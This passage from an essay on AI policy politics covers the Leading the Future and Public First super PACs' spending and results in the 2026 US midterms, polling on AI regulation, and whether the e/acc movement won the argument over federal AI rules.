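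### Leading the Future

Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman responded to the state laws by putting money into politics. Texas Public Radio names them as the founders of Leading the Future, a super PAC, or political committee that may spend without limit as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing and wants a single national framework with light rules. Its main opponent, Public First, has received money from Anthropic and wants stricter oversight.

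NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report, gives these totals for the two groups after the elections of 3 November 2026:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending in the Bores primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

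Leading the Future's win rate makes its record look much better than it was. According to a WIRED report relayed in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, most of the group's money went to candidates who were already expected to win, and it lost most of its competitive races. A committee that backed 40 certain winners and lost eight close races would still win 83 per cent of the time. The group's largest loss was on the Republican Darline Graham, who was defeated in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes this as the biggest general-election bet by any AI committee. Reports put the spending for her by the group and its close allies at between $4.1 million and $4.8 million.

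*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found the same pattern for the cryptocurrency and AI industries combined. Their side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning, and they had spent $74.7 million on losers and $28.3 million on winners. Most of that money probably came from crypto, since the crypto committee Fairshake alone spent $166 million over the whole campaign.

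The group did better in the primaries, where few people vote and advertising can introduce an unknown candidate. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* cites TechCrunch's figure of $27.38 million for the group's primary spending. Bores, who was running for Congress in Manhattan, lost in June. Leading the Future could hope that other state legislators would notice his loss. But Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him, so money alone can't explain the result.

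The victory also hurt the group in other ways. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI employees protested so strongly after the Bores race that Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. In October Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported five days before the vote that AI committees were changing tactics because both parties' voters had turned against them.

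The group's winning candidates did not always support its positions. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails and says that AI "could also destroy our kids".

Democrats won both houses of Congress, and anger about AI was at most part of the reason. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says that anger about data centres helped them in key races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, describe candidates in Texas, Ohio and Wisconsin who campaigned on the issue and won, but also mention that national conditions strongly favoured Democrats. Trump was very unpopular, and a committee that gave heavily to Republicans in close races would have done badly even if AI had not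 been an issue. The local votes, in which dozens of cities chose to restrict data centres, are clearer evidence because they concerned a single issue.

### What voters say about speed

Poll results on AI depend heavily on the options offered. In the spring of 2025, Gallup asked Americans whether they would rather keep rules for "AI safety and data security" even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. The question is useful because it includes a drawback of rules. But it combines AI safety with data security, which almost everyone wants, and it doesn't mention competition with China or the cures that slower development might forgo.

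In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked people whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or that it would not go far enough. Fifty-eight per cent said not far enough and 21 per cent said too far. Many of those who said not far enough probably did not know what the existing rules were.

Exit polls from November 2026 suggest that opinion has hardened since. In the NBC poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, Bloomberg reports. In polling cited by Daily Caller News Foundation, 56 per cent called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote. That question combined AI with data centres, so it counted voters angry about their electricity bills together with those who fear extinction. Neither exit poll included a question about how fast AI should advance, but the results make it hard to argue that the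 public shares e/acc's optimism, which Verdon had been campaigning to spread for four years.

### Did Verdon's side win?

Verdon told Hsu in mid-2026 that his side had won the argument over regulation, "at least for now". He was right in the narrow sense that Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, Congress had passed no general AI safety law, and Trump did not want one.

His side had less to do with this than he implies. Trump's interest in investment, the rivalry with China and lobbying by large companies would probably have produced much the same federal policy without Beff Jezos. The documented influence runs mainly through Andreessen, who had money, a former colleague in the White House and access to Trump, and who was arguing for technology and against regulation years before e/acc began. E/acc most plausibly added a vocabulary and some confidence. It gave people in technology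 a cheerful way to say in public that they were against slowing down, at a time when many of their employers were signing statements about extinction, and that may have mattered a good deal.

The claim was also shaky when he made it. California's law was already in force, New York's was due to take effect in January 2027, and he was speaking within days of the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic. A movement that wants power over AI to be widely distributed can't claim victory when the federal government drops its safety rules but can still shut off a company's models.

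His side does have one solid advantage, which is that a federal law is much easier to stop than to pass. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, pointed out after the election that regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A bill would then need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto, and his term lasts until January 2029. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money. If he is right, the new Democratic majorities will at least hold hearings and issue subpoenas, and the states will keep legislating unless judges stop them.
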